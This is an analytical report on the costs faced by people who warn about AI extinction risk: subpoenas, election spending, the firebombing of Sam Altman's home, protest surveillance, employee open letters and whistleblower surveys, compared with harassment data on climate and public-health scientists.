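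No court seems to have ruled on the nonprofits' own objections to the subpoenas. In August 2025 the judge overseeing evidence in Musk's case against OpenAI said they were reconsidering an earlier decision in OpenAI's favour after seeing how much evidence the company was trying to collect. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further inquiry into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and said that questions about Meta's role would have to wait. This weakened the justification for some of the requests to Encode, which covered the same subjects. OpenAI later beat Musk at trial, according to *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), but that has no bearing on whether the subpoenas were reasonable.

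All seven recipients stood in the way of a deal worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the subpoenas should not all be counted as penalties for warning about extinction. The Future of Life Institute does campaign about extinction, and OpenAI also sent a personal subpoena to the institute's president, Max Tegmark. But the San Francisco Foundation wanted the state to protect the charitable assets that OpenAI's nonprofit controlled, and Johnston was asking for transparency about the restructuring. PauseAI and Stop AI, which say much more about extinction and protest outside OpenAI's offices, are not among the seven.

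Achiam began his criticism with the words "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He had defended the company's openness in 2024, but he thought objecting to its legal tactics might put his future there at risk.

### Election spending

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light federal regulation of AI. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. By mid-2026 Leading the Future had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

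Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large AI companies publish safety protocols and disclose serious incidents. The bill also required them to ensure their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. It addressed catastrophe but not extinction specifically, and Bores later said he had not entered the race to make a point about AI.

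Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* describes the first advertisement against Bores, which said his bill would "crush innovation" and lead to job losses in New York. This may be exaggerated, but it criticizes a policy, and voters could compare it with the text of the bill. The advertisement also said that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX, were backing Bores. That was inaccurate, though Bores had received donations from people connected with effective altruism, which Bankman-Fried had supported before his arrest. Even if true, the claim would have been irrelevant to the bill's merits.

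The attack seems to have helped Bores at first. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores had been nowhere near the front of a crowded field, and that becoming the super PAC's first enemy boosted his campaign. But he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026. In his concession speech, he said that some of the most powerful people on the planet had wanted to make him "an example" (NOTUS, *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*).

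Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent about $8 million against him. Groups supporting him, including Public First Action, which Anthropic helps to fund, had spent $19 million, according to Fortune (2026). He lost despite this advantage in AI money. Negative advertising may work better per dollar, and some voters may have disliked AI companies fighting over their district. Lasher told both companies on election night that he would not take his cues from either. He also had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, so he might well have won without any AI company's involvement. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) likewise warned against reading the result as a simple victory for industry money.

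Both networks claimed success in November. The sums and results below are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| Network | What it wants | Spending | Winners among the candidates it backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

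The win rates are a poor measure of either network's influence, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. Its riskier choices did badly. It spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in strongly Republican South Carolina. It also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he backed the kind of state regulation its donors opposed.

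Writing an AI safety law does not necessarily end a political career. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, the architects of two of the most far-reaching state laws on AI, both won seats in Congress. Bores lost, but three cases are far too few to estimate how often such candidates win. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, mentioned human extinction in his speech after a decisive victory, saying that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning of it.

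Spending to defeat a politician over a law is ordinary politics, and critics of the AI industry do it too. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against each of two candidates, both of whom lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. A stronger complaint about such spending is that the threat of it may silence legislators who never become targets. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, accused Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking political risks on AI safety.

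If that was the plan, it hurt the people behind it. After the Bores race, Brockman withdrew a promised $25 million following heavy criticism from OpenAI employees. By November, *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) was quoting Bores as saying that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". He had an obvious reason to think so, and 2026 was a very good year for Democrats generally. Still, it seems very unlikely that a legislator who watched the results would now see AI safety as a dangerous subject, though one deciding how to vote in early 2026 had much less evidence to go on.

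### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, setting fire to an outer gate, and then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson, among other offences. Investigators said he had written online about his fear that AI would cause human extinction (The Next Web, 2026).

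People soon argued about who else was responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that commentators blamed Stop AI, among others, and The Verge wrote that Altman seemed to partly blame critical press coverage. Some people online called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist".

The last claim appears to be wrong. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and had never held a role, attended an event or taken part in a campaign. Its moderators had once warned him over an ambiguous message. PauseAI also disclosed that a moderator started deleting his messages after the attack, as is usual when the group bans someone, but stopped once colleagues realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI would probably have left that out if it were trying to hide a closer connection.

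According to Stop AI, Moreno-Gama joined its online forum, introduced himself and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was flying to Washington to prepare for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, she began getting questions about the attacker. She told Goldman that PauseAI US had no reason to think the attacker had much to do with the group, and that she felt "really smeared". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said that some members were anxious about people associating them with the attack. Goldman's article, published five days after the attack, does not mention anyone in either group who lost a job or a friend over it, but that was too early for most consequences to show.

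Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of the movement, said that Elmore never advocates violence. But she argued that when well-known people insist that extinction is imminent, young and anxious followers may become radicalised even though nobody has told them to hurt anyone. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warned that dismissing their concerns could itself breed resentment. PauseAI similarly argued that frightened people are more dangerous alone than in a movement that urges restraint.

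Nobody can tell from one suspect who is right. Moreno-Gama had read about extinction and had also met two groups that told him not to be violent, so both sides can claim him as an example. The dispute is still substantive, and campaigners who treat all such criticism as a smear are unfair to Weiss-Blatt. The people who called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist, however, were blaming particular people for an act those people had no part in.

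The word "doomer" makes this distinction harder to keep. The headline of Lozano and Oyekanmi's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) calls the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer". Two days later Weiss-Blatt used the same word for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It describes both men's beliefs accurately enough, but a reader who has just met it in a story about attempted murder will probably also think of violence the next time it appears, and a campaigner can do little about that.

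### Stop AI and the law

Stop AI's members have had more trouble with the police than any other AI-risk campaigners. The group favours nonviolent civil disobedience, whereas PauseAI forbids its volunteers to break the law. In early December 2025, San Francisco's county jail booked Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. The order followed an earlier arrest and left him free to campaign almost anywhere else in the city.

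These penalties should be counted separately from the subpoenas. The protesters meant to break the law and expected to face charges, so they largely chose to risk arrest. A stay-away order limits speech a little, because a protest is less effective a mile from its target, but like the arrests, it is a response to how they protested. Stop AI has also used the courts for publicity. In November 2025, a member of its legal defence team served a subpoena on Altman while he was on stage in a San Francisco theatre.

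The group's worst crisis, an internal one, came that month. Its other founder, Sam Kirchner, allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of its leaders, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. On 21 November, members found Kirchner's home unlocked and empty. They warned the security departments of the major AI companies that he might be a danger to himself or others, in a statement that Techdirt quotes. Callers told the police that he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

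PauseAI's leaders quickly pointed out that Stop AI was a separate organisation. But Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* notes that PauseAI had organised a protest jointly with Kirchner the year before. Given that link and the groups' similar names, outsiders could understandably confuse the two.

### Anthropic's tracking of protests

In September 2026, Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. The evidence came from job advertisements and a podcast in which two of the company's security managers discussed their work.

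One of them, Keon Ellison, described a trip by an Anthropic executive to a large city where activists were planning a protest. Samdesk, a company that Anthropic pays to detect risks, gave about an hour's warning that the organisers had moved the protest forward. Anthropic's staff chose another route and took the executive into the hotel through a service entrance. Ellison's colleagues also wanted to predict threats before anyone acted on them. A job advertised in August, with a salary of $180,000 to $230,000, involved investigating threats including terrorism, crime and "activism".

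Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. It had told the Wall Street Journal in July that it uses a "person-of-interest process" to track worrying behaviour over time and identify people who are becoming more dangerous.

Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, after the science fiction idea of arresting people for crimes they have not yet committed, but the phrase goes further than the evidence. Any company would check where a protest will be before sending an executive past it, and five months earlier someone had attacked the head of a rival company at home. Boguslaw does not identify a peaceful campaigner whom Anthropic followed or reported to the police. The job advertisement is more troubling, because it lists activism alongside terrorism and the company has not said what a person must do to be of interest. Neither a protester nor a journalist could find out whether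 Anthropic had a file on that protester.

The only report to the police known in any detail concerned a man who was not a campaigner. He had told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic called the police but would not show them the messages. The man later said he had been joking, and the police neither arrested nor charged him, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company, because it could be liable if it kept quiet and someone died. He also expected that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel pressure to report people the police should leave alone.

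### Threats on each side

The best-documented threats of violence have been against the staff of AI companies:

| When | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Callers said Kirchner was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices | Staff sheltered in place; Kirchner disappeared |
| 10 April 2026 | A petrol bomb hit Altman's home | Police arrested Moreno-Gama |
| 12 April 2026 | Someone fired a gun near Altman's home | Police arrested two people; it was unclear whether Altman was the target |
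| Reported in August 2026 | A Claude user wrote of having a rifle and of having Amodei in his sights | No arrest or charge |

This list is incomplete. Anthropic regularly alerts police departments around the country to threats, and the Wall Street Journal found that the company's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable list or count for campaigners. The only physical attack on a campaigner to receive much attention is the one Kirchner allegedly made on Hall, and both men belonged to Stop AI. Calvin and Johnston described fear and stress, but they were afraid of a company's lawyers. On present evidence, AI executives face more physical danger than campaigners do.

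That comparison is reasonably safe for firebombs, which reporters rarely miss, but much weaker for threatening messages. An AI company has a security department that keeps records, a press office, and a chief executive whose name is enough to make a story. A volunteer who gets an abusive email after a protest has none of these, and may keep quiet about it to avoid attracting more. Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative keeps a database of reported threats and harassment against local officials, in which The Verge found a handful of notable incidents connected with the backlash against AI. In one, masked protesters opposed to a computing facility went to a Michigan utility board member's home, where one of them allegedly smashed a printer on the lawn. A database built from such reports will include conspicuous incidents like this one but omit most abusive phone calls.

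Press coverage can also be late. OpenAI sent Calvin and Johnston their subpoenas in August 2025. The San Francisco Standard reported Calvin's in September, but he waited until October to describe its request about SB 53 because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill. The number of publicly known subpoenas rose to seven only after that. A news search at the end of August would probably have found none, although several had already arrived.

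A single event can also produce many articles. Common Dreams mostly retold Boguslaw's investigation, so a tally of stories about Anthropic's monitoring would count the same job advertisement twice. Less dramatic experiences tend to be reported only alongside more dramatic ones. Fortune covered Sizemore's anxious colleagues at Stop AI because a journalist was already writing about a firebombing.

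## Surveys and open letters as evidence of fear of speaking

A survey could record losses that journalists never hear about. Researchers could, for example, ask everyone who volunteered for PauseAI in a given year whether they had lost work, friends or money, or received threats. Surveys about AI risk have mostly covered other topics. A February 2026 survey of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, taken before a summit they were attending, covered the odds of catastrophe, the arrival of AGI and how the field should divide its resources. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. Many of them presumably speak about extinction in public, so two or three more questions would have given a rough count of losses for at least one group.

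The nearest thing to such a count comes from surveys of AI company employees about raising concerns at work.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's surveys

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a Berlin-based nonprofit that supports AI company staff who want to report dangers. Its current survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers the concerns they might raise, what would stop them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns, and which channels they could use. Respondents can skip any question, including who employs them. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and has promised to publish a report.

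AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, discussed an earlier survey in a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, while responses were still coming in. About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something they saw was a serious risk. None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and 55% worked at companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know it existed or where to find it.

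These results mostly reflect ignorance of the system rather than fear of punishment. In the most relevant answer, one person expected, in Koch's paraphrase, "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If retaliation usually takes that form, counts of dismissals will miss most of it.

For the earlier survey, AIWI sent a separate link for each company through its own network, then called publicly for responses, including on the podcast. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, has donated to AIWI and volunteered for it, and says OpenAI dismissed him from its GPT-4 testing programme after he took safety concerns to the board. Insiders who heard about the survey from him or from Koch were probably more worried than their colleagues. AIWI also has a cause to promote. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, it has lobbied AI companies in public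 and in private to publish their whistleblowing policies, and 100% of respondents to Koch's survey wanted this too. Large, varied groups rarely agree unanimously, so the sample was probably small, like-minded or both.

Differences in who responds could greatly distort a survey's results. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees fear retaliation. If 20% of them answer a survey and only 4% of the others do, 20 of the 56 respondents will report fear, or about 36%, when the true figure is 10%. But fear can also deter people from answering. If only 2% of the fearful employees answer and the others' response rate stays at 4%, 2 of the 38 respondents will report fear, or about 5%.

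AIWI has tried to reassure frightened employees by advising them to use a personal device and network, and by promising not to track IP addresses or collect metadata. But on the same page it says it monitors metadata on survey completion to catch impostors. It may mean two different kinds of data, but the apparent contradiction might well deter a nervous security engineer from taking the survey.

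Koch himself said there was very little data on retaliation. He relied on accounts from organisations that help whistleblowers and on public cases, such as Google's dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell after they raised concerns about bias in AI models. Neither case was about extinction. AI companies could provide better data by publishing how many concerns staff raise, how many of those staff later complain of retaliation, and what happens to the complaints. Koch knew of no leading AI company that shared such figures even with its own employees.

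### Thirteen signatures in 2024

Open letters are often better evidence than surveys because they show what people were willing to do. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that losing control of AI could result in human extinction, and wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation".

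| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, while five of the seven former employees gave theirs. If the five named signers had been picked at random from the eleven OpenAI signers, the chance that all five would be former employees is 1 in 22. The most likely explanation is that current employees thought they had more to lose.

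We can't tell how much more, because signing anonymously had no downside for them. An employee who saw a 2% chance of trouble might have made the same choice as one who expected to lose the job. Two former employees also hid their names. They may have been worried about new employers, or about the exit terms that threatened departing staff's vested equity, which had caused a national controversy only weeks earlier (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

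It is also unclear what the four expected OpenAI to object to. The signers wanted AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism, set up an anonymous way to report risks, and let staff criticise them openly. They also wanted protection for employees who reveal confidential information after other ways of raising a concern have failed. A manager who had no problem with talk of extinction might still have objected to that last demand. OpenAI's public reply was mild. A spokeswoman said rigorous debate was crucial, and the company had set up a hotline for anonymous concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Platformer found the signers' accusations thin, but noted that confidentiality agreements might be the reason.

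Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. He was still a research scientist there in the autumn of 2026, when The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quoted him as calling a 10% chance of extinction "ridiculously high". Signing evidently didn't end his career, but he is a well-known researcher, and most of the signers' complaints came from people at a different company.

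### More than a thousand in 2026

Two years later, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) by name. An early version lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories warned that AI progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research.

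The 2026 statement was safer to sign than the 2024 letter, so the increase from four anonymous OpenAI employees to about 350 named ones is weaker evidence that speaking about AI risk had become much safer. The 2024 signers demanded concessions from their own employers, whereas the 2026 signers asked a government to prepare for a slowdown that might never be needed, and their statement does not mention extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praises these choices for letting people sign without endorsing a pause or any particular view of the danger.

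OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so it is hard to imagine either company punishing someone for signing. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI fired that October, had signed, but so had OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders also signed, and an ambitious employee there might even have thought that signing would help their career.

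However, the endorsements can't explain all of the signatures. By thezvi's figures, about 1,130 people had already signed shortly after the announcement, so most had probably decided before either company publicly endorsed the statement. They may still have known that their bosses had signed. Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Bloomberg had already reported that employees were circulating the petition.

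A count that thezvi reproduces, by Andrew Trask, compares the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Google, which had the lowest share, told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely. OpenAI did endorse the statement, but its share was still only a third of Anthropic's. Anthropic probably employs more people who already worry about AI. We also can't assume that the 96% of employees who did not sign were frightened, since many will have disagreed, been busy or never seen the petition. According to thezvi, the organisers seem to have concentrated on prominent employees, who signed at a much higher rate and are also among the hardest to replace.

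The personal comments that 76 signatories added are better evidence that employees can speak frankly about the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people had to coordinate to slow it down to survive. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that in September another OpenAI employee, Marcus Williams, put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Both men made much stronger claims than the shared statement, and did so under their own names. We cannot tell from these claims how many colleagues would have liked to say the same.

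Employees kept asking for anonymity. In November 2026, Axios described arguments inside OpenAI and Anthropic over whether their most powerful internal models could ever be released safely. According to Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, Axios relied on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. But those sources were discussing unreleased products and private disagreements, and people in any industry usually ask for anonymity when they do that. The same people might be willing to post their estimates of extinction risk on X under their own names.

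### The Palisade interviews

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Palisade Research published filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several spoke openly about extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. According to smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that the group is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were the most likely to agree, and safety team members are over-represented.

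Former employees outnumber current ones in the films, and thezvi thinks this is because AI companies discourage current staff from talking about extinction risk. He mainly blames cultural pressure, but also a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. The interviews fit this account fairly well, since the only interviewee from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, had already left. Thezvi also argues that companies trying to use extinction as marketing would not restrict their employees like this.

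There are other explanations. Ladish left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. If the most worried people tend to leave, former employees will be over-represented in interviews about danger, even if companies let everyone speak. Former staff may also be easier for an outside group to approach, and they do not need an employer's approval. Palisade had released only 12 of the 22 interviews it had filmed, so the balance could change.

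The restrictions may also be ordinary press rules. In an online discussion in 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that large companies generally let staff talk to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them not to produce an embarrassing headline. Press offices often also require the right to edit a podcast. The researcher expected that an employee who kept saying on podcasts that the whole industry should stop would probably lose permission to appear, and would risk dismissal only by continuing to give interviews after being told not to. Another participant objected that leading scientists and company heads were already calling the situation dangerous, and thought that a researcher whose company silenced them for calmly agreeing should probably work elsewhere.

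Losing permission to give interviews is a real penalty for speaking, even if the company would do the same to an employee who embarrassed it over something else. Rules about interviews might also explain why Evan Hubinger could post his estimate of extinction risk on X while no current Anthropic employee appears in the published interviews. The researcher at Google DeepMind thought giving an unauthorised interview was much more serious than posting something provocative.

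Google DeepMind evidently allowed some interviews, since Nanda and his colleague Mary Phuong both appear in the series. Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade could help separate the explanations by publishing how many current and former employees it approached at each company, how many refused, and why. thezvi's account would look much stronger if current staff refused far more often and usually said their employer would not let them take part.

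### What surveys of belief leave out

Surveys of what researchers believe are much larger, but they are weak evidence of what happens to people who speak publicly. The latest round of Katja Grace's survey ran in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. The team emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,052 (about 10%) replied. After excluding people it had invited by mistake, the team analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. When the team combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

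This makes it hard to call the belief eccentric. But someone can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still think that protesters are cranks, or that a colleague who talks to newspapers is disloyal. The survey also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because the team drew its list from venues where those companies now publish less. For an employee of one of those companies who is deciding whether to speak, the reactions of colleagues and managers there matter most.

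A smaller survey asked about something closer to the campaigners' demands. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted it to slow down or stop. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true share may not be a majority.

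About 64% of the respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run. So researchers are not simply campaigners' allies or opponents. A researcher with mixed views might welcome a slowdown and still be annoyed by a colleague who accuses their shared employer of gambling with everyone's lives.

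### Public support and private penalties

The general public is more worried still. In October 2025, a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News found that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow its development. The institute campaigns on the subject, and counting regulation and slowing down together must have raised the total. But after Coxon's resignation, a separate national poll that thezvi quotes found nearly eight in ten in favour of slowing or stopping AI development.

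People can be punished for a view that most of the country shares partly because few feel strongly about it. Even after a week in which voters' attention to AI had jumped, the pollster David Shor ranked it only 22nd out of 39 issues in importance. In the YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Someone who tells a pollster that AI might kill everyone but finds chatbots useful is unlikely to protest when a stranger loses a job over that view.

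A bigger reason is that the public does not decide who gets hired, funded or invited to social events. Koch estimated that only a few thousand people could notice the most serious problems inside AI companies. A researcher's career in such a small field may depend on a manager, two or three possible employers and a couple of funders. Suppose it depends on five people, each with a 20% chance of disapproving of a public call to slow AI. The chance that at least one disapproves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Most campaigners could therefore have an influential critic even if the powerful people in the field shared the public's opinions.

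They probably don't have the same opinions, since many of them make a living from AI. A manager who dislikes what someone said may still do nothing about it. But a campaigner can conclude from one bad experience that speaking is dangerous, and a poll showing 80% support won't reassure them much.

### Misjudging what colleagues think

People may also be wrong about how their colleagues would react. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people in a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others reject it. Suppose 12 people in a team of 20 think their company should slow down, but only 3 ever say so. The other 9 conclude that they are in a small minority and keep quiet, and their silence misleads everyone else in the same way. Those 9 can be afraid to speak even if nobody has threatened them and all 12 would be safe speaking up.

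An open letter can break this pattern by showing everyone at once who agrees. The Center for AI Safety hoped that its one-sentence statement of 2023 would make such concerns easier to voice. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" that AI developers might need ways to coordinate. When agreement is common knowledge, each person knows that the others agree and that the others know this too, so nobody has to worry about being the first to speak.

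The 2025 discussion among AI company staff contains some hints that they misjudge one another. The Google DeepMind researcher would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees of AI companies had publicly called for all work like theirs to be shut down worldwide. More than 1,100 signed *Pacing the Frontier* the following July, but it asked for far less, so the prediction may still be right. An Anthropic employee who would have preferred a worldwide halt said that people could express such views inside the company without much penalty, but did not expect the same to be true elsewhere. Yet an OpenAI employee who opposed a pause wrote that staff should feel free to speak about these issues. A worried colleague might easily have mistaken that person's disagreement for hostility.

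However, quiet employees may just disagree with the campaigners. The Google DeepMind researcher did not publicly support a ban because it seemed politically unworkable and other policies looked more promising. The researcher also thought a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the company and make them harder to influence. Someone with these doubts about a ban would probably stay quiet even if the fear of annoying colleagues turned out to be unfounded.

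A survey would have to ask employees for both their own views and their guesses about their colleagues' views to measure how common misjudgment is. For example, it could ask whether they would think less of a colleague who publicly called for a halt to AI development, and then what share of their colleagues would. If 15% said they would but the average guess was 50%, much of the fear would be misplaced. If both figures were about 50%, employees would be judging their colleagues' views accurately. The survey would also need to report managers' answers separately, because tolerant colleagues can do little to protect an employee from an intolerant manager. It should also ask separately about stating a probability of extinction, calling for a halt and joining a protest.

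AIWI already asks people at six companies what stops them from speaking up, and could add these questions fairly easily. Asking them before and after a large open letter would show whether seeing more than a thousand names changes what employees think of one another. Most people like to see themselves as tolerant, so the first figure would probably be too low. Researchers would have to check it against what managers did when someone spoke up.

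## Measured costs of advocacy in other fields, and how to measure them here

Researchers have measured some of the costs of speaking out in climate science, public health, party politics and government service. Their figures don't apply to people who campaign about AI extinction risk, because the topics, employers and audiences differ, but most of their methods would.

### Scientists who spoke to the public

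In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had talked about COVID-19 in the media or on social media. According to Business Insider, 189 reported attacks on their credibility, the most common problem, and 134 reported emotional or psychological distress. It also lists 72 reports of threats of physical or sexual violence, 47 of death threats and six of physical attacks. According to Times Higher Education, 30% felt that their reputation had suffered. Reputational damage is closer to what AI campaigners describe, but the 30% figure is based on scientists' guesses about their own reputations.

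The survey grew out of a smaller one by the Australian Science Media Centre, which had heard stories of abuse from prominent scientists. The Centre questioned 50 researchers who had given interviews; 31 described abuse and 12 described threats of murder, assault or rape. Nature then adapted the questions and distributed them through science media centres in other countries, IFLScience reports. Scientists could ignore the invitation, so the results are open to selection bias. For example, if the invitation reached 3,000 scientists and everyone who had received a death threat replied, the true rate would be 47 in 3,000, or about 1.6%, instead of 15%.

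The campaign group Global Witness surveyed 468 climate scientists and published the results in April 2023. PBS's *39% of Climate Scientists Report Online Harassment* (2023) reports that 183 of them had experienced online harassment or abuse. Of these, 51% reported anxiety, 48% lost productivity and 21% depression. According to a Global Witness information sheet, the survey used the polling company YouGov's platform, and YouGov would anonymise the answers. The respondents were not a random sample of climate scientists.

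The same survey is better evidence of which scientists get abused. According to a passage reprinted on Desdemona Despair, 73% of scientists who appeared in the media at least once a month had experienced abuse, compared with 12% of those who never appeared. If abused scientists were keener to answer, both figures would be too high, so this can't easily explain such a large gap. But the groups were small, at about 61 and 89 people, and they probably differed in other ways. Abuse was also twice as common among scientists with more than ten papers as among those with fewer than six, so part of the gap may reflect longer careers. Media appearances also don't necessarily involve campaigning, since a scientist might only be explaining rising sea levels.

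Other surveys give very different figures. Blümel and Brandt found that most of the 2,600 German researchers they surveyed had not experienced severe attacks, although people in certain fields may be at higher risk. In a representative study by Oksanen and colleagues (2022), cited by Elephant in the Lab, 30% of researchers had experienced some form of harassment. In a survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 51% of respondents reported at least one kind of harassment during their careers, according to HR Career's *Scientists report COVID backlash*. Of more than 200 environmental campaigners who answered another Global Witness survey, 92% reported online abuse, according to The Ecologist's *Environmentalists targeted on social media*.

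Much of this variation probably comes from the questions. *Attacked, Harassed, Intimidated*, a review of research from the Netherlands and elsewhere, notes that researchers use the terms inconsistently, so one rude email in 20 years and a weekly death threat can both count as harassment. A survey of AI campaigners would be more useful if it asked about specific events in the past 12 months, such as a threat of violence or a message to the campaigner's employer.

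### Employees who report wrongdoing

Surveys of US federal employees provide a better denominator for reprisal rates because they include people who reported wrongdoing and suffered nothing. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed federal staff in 1992 and 2010. In both years, about a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and believed that others had identified them as the source said they had experienced reprisals or threats of reprisal.

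The true share could be higher or lower. The board counted reprisals as employees perceived them, and an employee who gets a bad review may conclude from it that the manager has identified them, which would put too many unhappy people in the group that believed it had been identified. But a survey of current staff also misses anyone whose agency had already forced them out. A similar survey at an AI company would have to go to all employees, unlike the AI Whistleblower Initiative's open survey, and to everyone who had left in the past year.

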